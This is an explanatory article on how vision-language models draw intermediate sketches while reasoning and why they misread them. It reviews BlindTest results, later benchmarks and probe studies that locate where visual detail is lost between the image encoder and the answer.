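# When vision-language models misread the sketches they draw while reasoning

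## How a model draws a sketch and reads it back

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some VLMs also draw while they work on a problem. For example, a model asked where two graphs meet may plot both graphs, read the plot back and then answer. An intermediate sketch is a picture that a model makes partway through a problem and receives back as input before it answers. A visual reasoning trace is the visible sequence of text and intermediate sketches that leads to the answer.

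Commercial models work this way too. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented o3 and o4-mini, two models since retired from ChatGPT, which could crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture while reasoning. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a Google model that writes Python code to mark up an image. To count the fingers on a hand, it draws a box and a number over each one, then inspects the labelled picture.

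Much of a sketch's appeal is that a person can easily check it. But even when the sketch is correct, the model may misread it or base its answer on something else. Both are possible because of the way an image enters a VLM.

### From pixels to the language model

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the three standard parts that most VLMs have. An image encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical features. A projector converts those features into vectors of the size the language model uses. The language model then processes these vectors together with the text.

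The encoder usually begins by cutting the image into small squares, called patches; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, then repeatedly updates every vector using the others, so that each carries some information about its own patch and some about the rest of the image. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, by analogy with a language model's tokens, which are words and pieces of words. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the visual tokens join the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The context is the running sequence of everything the model can use to produce its next word.

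Models compress a sketch considerably when they read it back. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, 4,096 in all, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels on a side. Qwen3-VL keeps a finer grid. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges each 2 by 2 block of features into one token, and the formula in *VTCBench* (2025) gives one token for every 32 by 32 pixels. Closed models also divide images into patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* splits a 1024 by 1024 image into a 32 by 32 grid.

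In most VLMs, the encoder also processes the image without access to the question. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) calls this "late fusion", in which the system extracts visual features before the language model combines them with the text. A plot therefore produces the same visual tokens whether the user asks what colour a line is or how many times it crosses another. If those tokens lack a detail, the language model cannot recover it from the pixels without requesting a new crop and having it encoded.

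### Three ways to draw

A model that outputs only text most commonly draws by writing plotting code. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (Menon, Zemel and Vondrick, 2024) prompts a model to write Python code using either Matplotlib, a plotting library, or Turtle, which moves a pen around a canvas. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the code and produces the image.

A model can also draw strokes on top of an existing picture. In *SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026), the model lists the coordinates of each stroke as text, and a program renders the strokes as a separate layer over the user's image, without changing the image itself.

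The remaining route is to generate the pixels directly. This requires a unified model, which both interprets and generates images. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) introduced BAGEL, the base for several such systems, including ThinkMorph. BAGEL's generating half works on a compressed numerical version of the image. A decoder then converts the result into an ordinary colour picture, as *COOPER* (2025) describes.

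(The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) divides the field a little differently, into fixed tools, code, and internally generated images. Cropping and zooming are typical of the fixed tools. They return a new picture to the model but add no marks to it.)

When a model draws with code or strokes, it writes out the coordinates. If it draws a line ending at (12, 7), those numbers appear in the output, and anyone can compare them with the question. A generated picture shows the line but provides no written coordinates to compare.

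### The loop

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual SKETCHPAD*, describe drawing and reading as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model starts with a context that holds the question and any images. It writes a plan (the thought), for instance to add an auxiliary line to a geometry diagram. It then writes code that draws the line (the action). The surrounding software runs the code and returns the new diagram (the observation). After one round the context has grown:

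new context = (old context, thought, action, observation)

The cycle repeats until the model judges that it has enough to answer.

The step that matters most for misreading comes between the action and the next thought, when the rendered sketch goes through the image encoder. The encoder splits the sketch into patches and computes features, which are then projected into visual tokens that enter the context. A person who draws a line watches it appear and knows where the pencil went, but a VLM writes plotting code and a separate program produces the pixels. The encoder processes the sketch like any other image. It receives only the pixels, with no information about whether the model intended the lines to cross twice. Writing correct plotting code and reading a plot are separate abilities, and a model can be much better at the first.

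The unified model BAGEL has one encoder for understanding images and another for generating them, so it must process a generated sketch twice to interpret it. *Uni-cot* (2025) reports that generating an image takes about 4,096 tokens and encoding it for understanding takes about 4,900 more. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) stresses that text, understanding tokens and generation tokens all share one context window in BAGEL, and *Visual-Aware CoT* (2025) describes how the model appends the result of each step to the sequence and continues from there. A unified model may therefore have some access to how it made a sketch as well as to the finished sketch. *DeepSketcher* (2025) proposes a design that manipulates the image inside the model, without running code or repeatedly re-encoding the image.

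### The drawing record

The formula for the new context includes both the picture (the observation) and the code that drew it (the action). The code, coordinates or stroke list that produced a sketch is its drawing record, which may stay in the model's context as text. If it does, the model can find the answer in the record instead of the picture, for example by doing arithmetic on the coordinates without using any visual tokens.

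In the geometry problems of Hu and colleagues, this text covers more than the model's own additions, because the model receives the original diagram together with its Matplotlib code. In one of Collins and colleagues' modes, the model draws one stroke per turn, and each turn it receives an image showing all earlier strokes, along with the same strokes as text. In their main experiments, Menon and colleagues passed on the image without the earlier exchange. They did this to use fewer tokens, but they say it also guarantees an answer faithful to the image, which is not guaranteed when the code stays in the input. This guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the model can still guess, or calculate the answer if the question remains in the input and states the coordinates.

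A unified model does not record its sketch as text. The generation tokens may remain in the context, but a person cannot read coordinates from them, and there is no line of code that an experimenter can delete to see how the result changes.

### Two lines on a grid

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues use images of two coloured lines that cross zero, one or two times, and the task is to count the crossings. Each line consists of two straight segments joining three points, at the left edge, the middle and the right edge of the canvas. The heights of the points come from an invisible 12 by 12 grid.

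Take a red line through (0, 2), (6, 9) and (12, 3), and a blue line through (0, 8), (6, 4) and (12, 7). Subtracting blue's height from red's at the three points gives

- at x = 0: 2 − 8 = −6
- at x = 6: 9 − 4 = +5
- at x = 12: 3 − 7 = −4

Red starts below blue, is above it in the middle and ends below it. Both lines are straight within each half, so they cross exactly once in each, or twice in total. In the left half, red minus blue is −6 + (11/6)x, which is zero at x = 36/11, or about 3.27. In the right half, it is 5 − (3/2)(x − 6), which is zero at x = 28/3, or about 9.33.

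Now suppose a model has written code to plot the six points. The code already contains the points, and the signs of three subtractions (minus, plus, minus) are enough to give the answer 2. The model could therefore produce that answer even if the plot were never returned to it.

Reading the answer 2 from the picture is a separate task. If the plot fills a canvas of 768 by 768 pixels, one of the sizes that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues use, each grid unit is 64 pixels wide and the crossings lie about 209 and 597 pixels from the left edge. At one token per 32 by 32 pixels, Qwen3-VL would represent the canvas as 24 by 24 visual tokens. Both crossings fall in the thirteenth row from the top, one in the seventh column and one in the nineteenth. A canvas of 384 by 384 pixels would have only 144 tokens, one for each square of the grid. From these tokens, the language model has to determine that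 the red and blue lines cross in two places, rather than just coming close, and count both crossings. If it detects only one, it reports 1. This can happen even when every number in its code is correct and a person would see both crossings at a glance.

### What went wrong when the answer is 1

A final answer of 1 could have several histories.

The model may have mistyped a point. If its code puts the end of the blue line at (12, 2) instead of (12, 7), the differences become −6, +5 and +1, and the plotted lines cross only once. This is a drawing error, meaning that the sketch itself is wrong or unclear and would mislead a careful person too. A sketch can be unclear even if all its numbers are right, for example when a legend box covers the second crossing or two lines are the same colour. The renderer can also introduce the fault. The program of Collins and colleagues fits a smooth curve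 to any stroke with more than two points, so if a model drew the red line as one three-point stroke, the line would lose its sharp bend at x = 6. The model would need to use two separate strokes to keep the bend.

A person can find a drawing error by comparing the sketch with the question, without running the model again. Menon and colleagues sort failures this way. When the code produced an image, they ask whether they could easily get the correct answer from it themselves. If so, they attribute the mistake to perception, and if not, to the drawing.

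A reading error occurs when the sketch is correct and clear to a person, but the model reports something else from it. An example is reporting one crossing from the plot when the blue line ends at (12, 7) and both crossings are plainly visible. OpenAI listed this among the limitations of o3 and o4-mini, warning that visual misinterpretations could lead to a wrong final answer even when the tool calls had moved the reasoning forward correctly. A wrong answer alongside a correct plot isn't enough to establish a reading error, because the model may have ignored the plot and made an arithmetic mistake, for instance by stopping after the first change of sign. A tester can check by giving the model only the plot, with the coordinates removed from the question and the history, and asking for the number of crossings. If the model still reports one crossing across many such images, it is misreading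 them.

A sketch is unused if removing it leaves the model's answers essentially unchanged, whether they are right or wrong. Nobody can identify an unused sketch just by reading the trace, because the trace may look the same as one with a useful sketch. Identifying it requires an intervention, an experiment that removes, replaces or corrupts the sketch, keeps everything else fixed and measures how the answer changes. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) comes close to this with models that crop and zoom. It compares each model's normal run with a second run in which a new instruction tells the model to work without tools and the software treats any tool call as plain text. This removes both the decision to use a tool and the picture the tool returns. For the two lines, a narrower intervention could keep the plotting code in the context and withhold only the plot. If the model still answers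 2, the coordinates were enough to produce that answer.

An experimenter can also test whether the model follows the code or the plot by keeping the correct code in the context but returning the faulty plot, which has only one crossing. An answer of 2 matches the code, and an answer of 1 matches the plot. This only works if the model counts two crossings in the correct plot. If it sees one crossing in both plots, it can't detect the swap.

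A model can misread its sketch and then answer without using it. For example, it may write that the lines appear to cross once, then work through the coordinates and correctly answer 2. A grader who checks only the final answer would mark that run correct and miss the misreading.

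## BlindTest: reading lines, intersections and counts

The pair of coloured lines comes from BlindTest, the benchmark that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues introduced in 2024 to measure how well VLMs read simple drawings. The researchers generated every image with scripts and gave each model a finished picture with a question about it. This makes a wrong answer easier to interpret than one at the end of a visual reasoning trace. The model did not draw the lines and has no plotting code to consult, so if it answers 1 when they cross twice, it has misread them. A right answer is weaker evidence of how well the model reads, because with only three possible answers it will often guess correctly.

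Optometrists' visual acuity tests inspired BlindTest. The researchers avoided real eye charts because models may have seen them on the Internet and because GPT-4o already did very well on them in early trials. Eye charts typically show single symbols with space around them, whereas BlindTest's shapes touch, overlap, nest or lie close together. The researchers expected late fusion to lose the exact positions of such shapes.

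### The seven tasks

- Line intersections: the model counts how often a red and a blue line meet. There are 1,800 images, 600 for each of the answers 0, 1 and 2, in three canvas sizes and two line widths.
- Two circles: the model decides whether two filled circles of equal size touch or overlap. The distance between their edges runs from an overlap of a quarter of a diameter to a gap of half a diameter. Circle size, orientation and canvas size also vary, for 768 images in all.
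- Circled letter: a red oval surrounds one letter in a string, and the model names the letter. The strings are "Acknowledgement", "Subdermatoglyphic" (a long English word with no repeated letters) and a random string of 20 letters.
- Overlapping shapes: the model counts five to nine interlocking circles in two rows, like an extended Olympic logo, or the same number of pentagons. There are 240 images of each, with different sizes, colours and line widths.
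- Nested squares: the model counts two to five squares, each lying inside the previous one without touching it. There are 120 images.
- Rows and columns: the model counts both in a grid of between 3 by 3 and 10 by 10 cells, and must get both numbers right. Half of the 264 grids are empty and half have a random word in every cell.
- Coloured paths: on a simplified subway map with four stations, the model counts the single-coloured paths between two of them. The answer is 1, 2 or 3, and the paths wind along an invisible 18 by 18 grid. There are 180 maps.

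The researchers asked every question in two wordings and averaged the results. They did not test people, so the human score of 100% they use for comparison is what they expect from anyone with normal sight. That seems reasonable for most of these pictures, but less obviously so for the hardest two-circle images, where the gap is a twentieth of a diameter and can be under three pixels on the smallest canvas.

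### Scores in 2024

The four main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are now old, and their scores are of historical interest. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with circles and pentagons on separate rows.

| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line intersections | 33.33 | 41.61 | 66.94 | 43.41 | 75.36 | 56.84 |
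| Two circles | 50.00 | 75.91 | 93.62 | 86.46 | 90.82 | 86.70 |
| Circled letter | 5.77 | 74.23 | 83.29 | 72.06 | 87.88 | 79.36 |
| Overlapping circles | 20.00 | 41.25 | 20.25 | 29.79 | 66.46 | 39.44 |
| Overlapping pentagons | 20.00 | 20.21 | 24.17 | 1.87 | 77.71 | 30.99 |
| Nested squares | 25.00 | 55.83 | 87.08 | 65.00 | 92.08 | 74.99 |
| Rows and columns | 4.55 | 39.58 | 39.39 | 36.17 | 74.26 | 47.35 |
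| Coloured paths | 33.33 | 53.19 | 53.13 | 31.11 | 58.19 | 48.90 |
| Average | 24.00 | 50.23 | 58.48 | 45.73 | 77.84 | 58.07 |

The four models averaged 58.07%, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%. The researchers also tested eight open models, the best of which averaged 45.92%.

The line-intersection task is the closest to plotting two functions and looking for the points where they meet. GPT-4o scored only eight points above chance on it. Accuracy tended to fall as the two lines came closer together, but the models generally did worst on images with no crossing. All of them except Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported crossings between lines that were far apart. So a model reading back its own plot could report an intersection that isn't there as well as miss one that is.

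Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, but got a quarter of these line plots wrong. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that models recognise the overall trend of a plot but cannot extract details such as which lines cross. If so, a high score on chart questions is weak evidence that a model can read a crossing from its own sketch.

The two-circle scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "no" would average about 66%, well above the 50% in the chance column. The circles do not overlap at 11 of the 16 distances, and they do not touch at 10 of the 16. GPT-4o beat the always-"no" score by only ten points, and it still made mistakes when the gap was as wide as a circle's radius. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "no" when the circles were close. Orientation also affected accuracy, in a way that would be strange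 for a person. On the middle canvas size, GPT-4o scored 89.84% when one circle was above the other and 70.70% when they lay on a diagonal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the circles side by side.

In the circled-letter task, every model could spell out the whole string with the oval drawn on it, but the models sometimes misidentified the circled letter, usually naming one next to it. When the oval was around the "n" of "Acknowledgement", Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "t" 27% of the time. In other errors, the model merged the oval with the letter and reported "@" for a circled "a". A mark that a model adds to highlight part of a picture can therefore change what it reads there.

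Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the subway maps fell as more paths left each station, from 93.33% with one path to 58.33% with two and 22.91% with three, which is worse than guessing.

### The pull of the familiar

Every model counted five circles correctly at least 83% of the time. With six circles, accuracy dropped to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One extra circle hardly complicates the picture, so the researchers looked at which wrong numbers the models gave.

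When an image contained more than five circles, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" 99.74% of the time, which is all but one of its 384 answers (192 images, each with two wordings of the question). Its overall score on circles, 20.25%, is almost exactly what a program that always printed "5" would get. Claude 3 Sonnet answered "5" 64.32% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so around 15% of the time.

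Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five interlocking rings and presumably appears very often in training data. Their pentagons are a good control because the arrangement and counts are the same, but no famous logo has this form. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" only 10.94% of the time for pentagons, but its mistakes were more varied and its accuracy rose only to 24.17%. The logo therefore explains which wrong number Gemini gave for circles, but not why it could not count the shapes.

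(Five of the eight open models scored exactly 20.00% on circles. Since each count from five to nine occurs equally often, this is the score of any model that gives the same answer every time. The score alone doesn't reveal which number it was.)

Someone reading a visual reasoning trace can't detect this kind of error from the wording alone. A model that draws seven interlocking rings and reports five may sound just as sure as one that has counted them.

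There is a related effect in the grids, where the four models counted both the rows and columns of an empty grid correctly only 34.37% of the time, often missing by one or two. With a random word in each cell, their accuracy rose to 60.33%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 59.84% to 88.68%. The words add a lot of clutter, so clutter cannot be the main difficulty here. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that models are more used to tables with something in them.

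Another possibility is that models locate text better than they locate bare shapes. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) supports this. Models had to transcribe every cell of 15 by 15 grids, some of whose cells were filled, without using code or image-processing tools. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better when the filled cells were marked with text symbols than with solid squares, and adding gridlines around the squares made little difference. Text recognition seems a more likely explanation than familiarity with tables, because a 15 by 15 array of symbols doesn't look much like an everyday table. The advantage with text may also be why it makes sense for a model to write a number over each finger before counting them, as Gemini 3 Flash does.

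### Moving the shapes apart

The models might score low because the questions are badly worded, because they can't do what the questions require, such as counting to nine, or because the shapes are too close together for them to separate. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested the last explanation by spreading the shapes out while keeping the questions the same.

The researchers also moved the overlapping shapes apart in steps until they no longer overlapped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had counted almost no set of overlapping pentagons correctly, gained 91 points, and GPT-4o gained 22. Since the wording and the numbers of shapes hadn't changed, neither the wording nor an inability to count can be the main cause of the two Claude models' errors. Either could still be the main cause for Gemini 1.5 Pro,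 which continued to have trouble with more than six shapes however far apart they were. The researchers again attributed this to the Olympic logo.

When one to three spaces were inserted between neighbouring letters in the circled-letter task, Claude 3 Sonnet gained 21 points, GPT-4o gained 13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95%. In only 12 of its 40 remaining mistakes did Claude 3.5 Sonnet name a neighbouring letter. In 13 it took the oval for part of the letter, and in 15 it read "q" as "g". Spacing had removed most of the confusion about position, and most of the remaining mistakes were about shape.

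For the subway maps, the researchers made the paths straighter. Their program draws each path one grid cell at a time, and they raised the probability of continuing straight from 0.33 to 0.6 and then 0.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 30 points, but GPT-4o gained only two. With one path per station and the straightest paths, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 99%.

These are good experiments, though each changes more than one thing. Straighter paths have fewer turns and also cross less often. Circles that stand apart are easier to separate and also look less like the Olympic logo. So the spacing results show that the models could do the tasks on easier pictures, but not that distance alone made the original pictures hard.

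Spacing also has limited use in a model's own sketches. A model can spread out the boxes in a diagram or the labels on a map, but if it has to find where two graphs meet, the lines have to come together at the point it needs to read.

Accuracy on line intersections and the two circles was about the same for all three canvas sizes, which is evidence against another simple explanation, that the images had too few pixels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did improve with size on the overlapping shapes. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o because the researchers left the resolution setting on automatic, so OpenAI's system chose between a low-resolution mode, with 85 visual tokens for the entire image, and a more detailed one. If it chose the low-resolution mode, a larger canvas gave the language model no additional tokens.

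### More thinking, more examples

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that two "slow-thinking" VLMs, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, scored lower than their ordinary counterparts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 71.59%, against 72.75% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap was wider on line intersections, where the thinking version scored 77.50% and the ordinary version 85.44%. QVQ, an open model, scored 11.65 points below its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2-VL.

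Too little reasoning was not the problem for these models. All their additional thinking was in text. A model that had miscounted the circles repeated the wrong count in its reasoning, and one that tried to follow the subway lines step by step still missed some of them. The result covers only two early thinking models, and it does not extend to models that can crop, enlarge or redraw the picture while they think, because those models receive new visual tokens as they do so.

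Better prompting did not seem to help either. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two solved examples of the two-circle task, Claude's accuracy dropped from 91.66% to 77.93% and GPT-4o's from 72.69% to 68.00%. A more elaborate prompting method also lowered both scores. The researchers concluded that the models understood the questions but were limited by their vision.

Later work on the line task complicates this conclusion. In *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration*, Kim, Shimose and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically searches for ways to edit or supplement an image so that a particular model reads it better. For line intersections, the best method it found for Gemini 2.5 Flash was to show the model a few example pictures with their correct counts, which raised accuracy from 73.0% to 90.5%. The same examples raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy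 from 66.3% to 82.9% and GPT-4o's from 8.2% to 59.1%. Gains this large suggest that at least some of the errors came from how the models understood the task or turned what they saw into a number. GPT-4o's starting score of 8.2% supports this reading, since random guessing would give about 33%. Both studies can be right, because the earlier one gave examples for circles and this one gave examples for lines.

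In one of two further approaches, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained Bunny, a small open model, on between 10,000 and 100,000 two-circle images. Its accuracy rose from below 20% to at most 36.8%, and larger training sets did not help. Scores this low on a yes-or-no question suggest that the model had problems other than poor vision. After training on 50,000 images, for example, it produced no answer at all. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether training can work in general.

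In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet redrew BlindTest images by writing code in several formats, including SVG and Python. It usually got the general arrangement right, but often changed the number of crossings or shapes, or separated circles that had been touching. This task is the reverse of reading back a sketch, since the model starts from a picture and writes the code to draw it. A mistake in the new picture could come from misreading the original or from writing the wrong coordinates.

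In two small open models, simple classifiers trained on the image encoder's output solved the line and circle tasks almost perfectly, which suggests that the language model loses the visual detail.

### BlindTest scores in 2026

Some newer models come close to a perfect score on BlindTest as a whole. Alibaba's Qwen team lists results under the name "VlmsAreBlind" in its model card for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5 mini scores 75.8, Qwen3-VL-235B 79.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 85.5. Three models from the Qwen3.5 series, which the research firm SemiAnalysis dates to February 2026, score between 96.7 and 97.0.

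Qwen reports these figures for its own models and gives only a single overall score for each. If it weighted the eight rows of the 2024 table equally, a model with an average of 96.9 could not have scored below about 75% on any of them. Even that score would be above the 2024 average on six of the rows, and far above it on overlapping shapes, grids and coloured paths.

The near-perfect average may not carry over to other drawings. In 2024 the researchers could argue that memorisation was unlikely because their tasks were new. They then published the images and the code that makes them, so any developer can now generate as many two-line plots or Olympic-style logos as they like and train a model on them. Nothing in Qwen's table indicates that this happened. But a model trained on BlindTest's exact format could do well there and still misread a plot with three curves, a legend and axis labels.

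The most recent scores for individual tasks come from Kim and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 and 2025 on four of the seven tasks. They ran Gemini with its thinking mode off. In each cell of this table, the left number is the accuracy on the original image and the right number is the accuracy with the best method the search found for that model.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
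|---|---|---|---|
| Line intersections | 73.0 → 90.5 | 66.3 → 87.8 | 8.2 → 57.1 |
| Circled letter | 78.8 → 83.7 | 76.1 → 80.5 | 61.1 → 85.4 |
| Coloured paths | 60.0 → 62.8 | 59.7 → 60.6 | 49.6 → 61.0 |
| Overlapping shapes | 50.4 → 52.4 | 65.1 → 72.0 | 36.4 → 46.2 |

GPT-4o scored 41.61% on line intersections in the 2024 study and 8.2% in the later one. Different prompts or a different version of the model might explain the gap, which is a reason not to compare scores from the two tables too closely. In the later table, accuracy on line intersections improved greatly with the right presentation. Accuracy on coloured paths barely changed for Gemini and Claude, and accuracy on overlapping shapes changed only a little more, so following a winding path and separating interlocking outlines look like the harder problems for models of that generation.

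The best presentation also varied by model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the best method found in the search was to cut the line plot into three overlapping pieces. The model counts the crossings in each piece, and the final answer is the first count minus the second plus the third, presumably to cancel crossings that appear twice. For GPT-4o, the method found was to crop the important regions. When Kim and colleagues applied that method to Claude, its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 35.0%. A sketch that one model reads well may therefore suit another poorly, even if a person finds it clear.

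Kim and colleagues also used the Visual Sketchpad framework to let the models decide how to mark up each image. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3% on line intersections, which is no better than guessing, and from 50.4% to 16.3% on overlapping shapes. Claude's accuracy on the circled letters, however, rose from 76.1% to 90.7%. A model that misreads a picture can also misjudge which marks would help, and it then has a more complicated picture to read.

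There seem to be no published scores from 2026 for BlindTest's two circles, nested squares, or rows and columns tasks individually, and none for the strongest models of late 2026 on any individual BlindTest task. The missing evidence has to come from other benchmarks.

### Newer tests of seeing and counting

Liu's *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) provides the best evidence on grids. Liu identifies BlindTest's grid and path tasks as closely related to his own. His main drawings are square lattices of numbered dots joined by line segments, with some segments missing. A model first writes out what it sees, then answers a counting question about it, such as how many routes connect two opposite corners without visiting a dot twice. Liu scores the transcription and the answer separately, which distinguishes reading errors from counting errors.

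On the smaller drawings, which go up to 6 by 6 dots, misreading very rarely caused Gemini 3.8 Flash to answer wrongly. Of its 144 wrong answers across all of Liu's drawing types, 115 came with a perfect transcription. It also failed the other 29 questions when given the correct structure as text, so reading those drawings correctly would probably not have been enough. The difficulty was in computing the counts, which can be enormous. One 4 by 5 drawing has 324,268 spanning trees (ways of keeping just enough segments to connect all the dots). BlindTest never requires a count above ten, so models' errors on it much more plausibly come from misreading the image.

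Reading is again the weak point on lattices of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 dots. Gemini 3.8 Flash solves nearly every problem when it receives an exact list of the segments and can write code to count. When it has to read the segments from the picture, it misses 2.8% of the horizontal ones and 0.8% of the vertical ones in a single look. A full 10 by 10 lattice has 90 horizontal segments, so the model would typically miss two or three, and one missing segment is enough to change the count.

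Rereading the same picture has limited benefit because the model tends to miss the same segments each time. Liu compared two ways of getting a second reading. In both, the model settled disagreements between the two readings by looking at a small crop. It transcribed 57 of 96 large grids exactly when both readings were of the upright image, and 86 when the second was of a rotated copy. It is therefore probably better for a model checking its own sketch to redraw or rotate the picture than to reread it.

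The trouble with horizontal segments may have appeared earlier in BlindTest, where the 2024 models counted columns correctly 70.53% of the time and rows only 60.83%. Counting rows depends on seeing the horizontal lines. This may be a coincidence, because the models and tasks are very different and GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern.

Reading a small, regular, clearly labelled grid appears to be nearly solved for at least one recent model, but reading a large grid does not. Scores are lower on more crowded pictures. *SketchVLM* adds results from 2026 on mazes and counting. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests models on 250 scientific figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 89.2% of its counting questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 76.1%. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) also covers language and knowledge. On its three main groups of tasks, GPT-5.5 scored between 55.81% and 84.65%,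 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 66.28% and 84.13%.

BlindTest scores contrast most sharply with those on BabyVision, another benchmark of basic visual abilities. Qwen3.5-27B scores 96.9 on BlindTest, but Qwen's model card lists two BabyVision scores for it, 44.6 and 34.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 85.5 on BlindTest and 18.6 on BabyVision. For larger models, Alibaba Cloud lists BabyVision scores of 14.2 for Claude Opus 4.5, 34.4 for GPT-5.2 and 49.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. A model can therefore get nearly everything right on BlindTest and still fail more than half of BabyVision. Both tables compare models only with one another, so they don't show how far each is from human performance.

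## Where visual detail is lost between the image encoder and the answer

BlindTest scores measure how often a model misreads a drawing, but not where in the model the detail is lost. If two lines cross twice and the model answers 1, the image encoder may not have registered both crossings, or it may have registered them and the language model still answered incorrectly. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) defines a visual-representation failure as one where the model never encodes the evidence, and a visual-utilization failure as one where it encodes the evidence but doesn't use it successfully. Both produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have to examine the features between the image encoder and the answer to tell which failure occurred.

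### The BlindTest probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal features while leaving the model itself unchanged. It computes a score for each possible answer c:

score for c = w_c · h + b_c

Here h is the list of features, w_c holds one learned weight per feature, and b_c is a learned constant. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Since it can only multiply features by weights and add them up, it can't do much visual processing itself. If it answers correctly on new images, the features must already contain the answer, or something closely correlated with it, in a fairly accessible form.

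Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5 with 4.2 billion. LLaVA-OneVision uses a variant of the SigLIP encoder and Phi-3.5 uses CLIP, the two most common choices. For the line task, the researchers generated 6,300 new images and used 4,410 to train the probe, 945 to choose its best version and 945 to test it. They split 11,100 two-circle images into 8,880 for training, 1,110 for choosing the best version and 1,110 for testing.

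An image produces hundreds or thousands of patch vectors, which the researchers averaged into one before training. They probed the features just before and just after the projector. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Probe before projector | Probe after projector | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, line intersections | 99.47 | 99.58 | 33.14 |
| Phi-3.5, two circles | 99.82 | 99.73 | 73.21 |
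| LLaVA-OneVision, line intersections | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.78 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, two circles | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.63 |

The lowest probe score was 99.47%, or five mistakes in 945 images. Phi-3.5 itself did no better than guessing on the same task. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language models have access to the necessary information but fail to decode it into correct answers.

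### What a successful probe leaves open

The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 4,410 labelled line plots, while the VLM received only a question. The probe could also use the labels to learn which feature values go with which answers. Suppose some combination of features responds wherever two lines cross, so that its average over the image, suitably scaled, is a number s equal to 0, 1 or 2. A probe with the scores 0, s − 0.5 and 2s − 2 for the three answers would always be right. But s is only an amount of "crossing", and a language model would have to learn from its own training data to connect s = 2 with the word "two".

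A further test showed how much the choice of training pictures matters. A probe trained on circles very close to touching was also perfect on circles with wider gaps or deeper overlaps, but a probe trained on the wider gaps and deeper overlaps did poorly on the close circles, although the encoder was the same. A language model trained mostly on well-separated objects could also do poorly on close ones. That would explain why moving BlindTest's shapes apart helped some models so much, even if their encoders had captured the original shapes well enough.

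The line probes transferred less well. In one set of results, performance fell 24% going from close lines to distant ones and 39% going from distant to close. So a probe can be nearly perfect on images like its training images without having learned a general way to count crossings.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues argue that if the smallest models encode enough information, larger and commercial ones probably do too. That is plausible for these two tasks, which each have only two or three possible answers and a plain white background, but an encoder has to capture more detail to represent a plot with four curves and a legend.

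Another of their comparisons supports the conclusion without any probe. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision has the same encoder as the 0.5-billion one, but its larger language model made better use of the encoder's output. The 72-billion model was much better at naming circled letters and counting shapes once there was more space between them.

### Tests of the language model in 2025 and 2026

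Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, mostly avoided the problem of labelled examples. In several of their tasks, one photograph has a marked point, a second has four candidate points, and the model must choose the candidate that matches. The researchers read an answer directly from the encoder, without any training, by comparing its features at the marked point with those at each candidate and picking the most similar.

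On pairs that show the same scene in different light or from a different viewpoint, this readout was correct 81.9% of the time with the DINOv2 encoder. A VLM built on the same encoder scored 17.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When Fu and colleagues replaced the photographs with a blank image, the VLM scored 25.1%.

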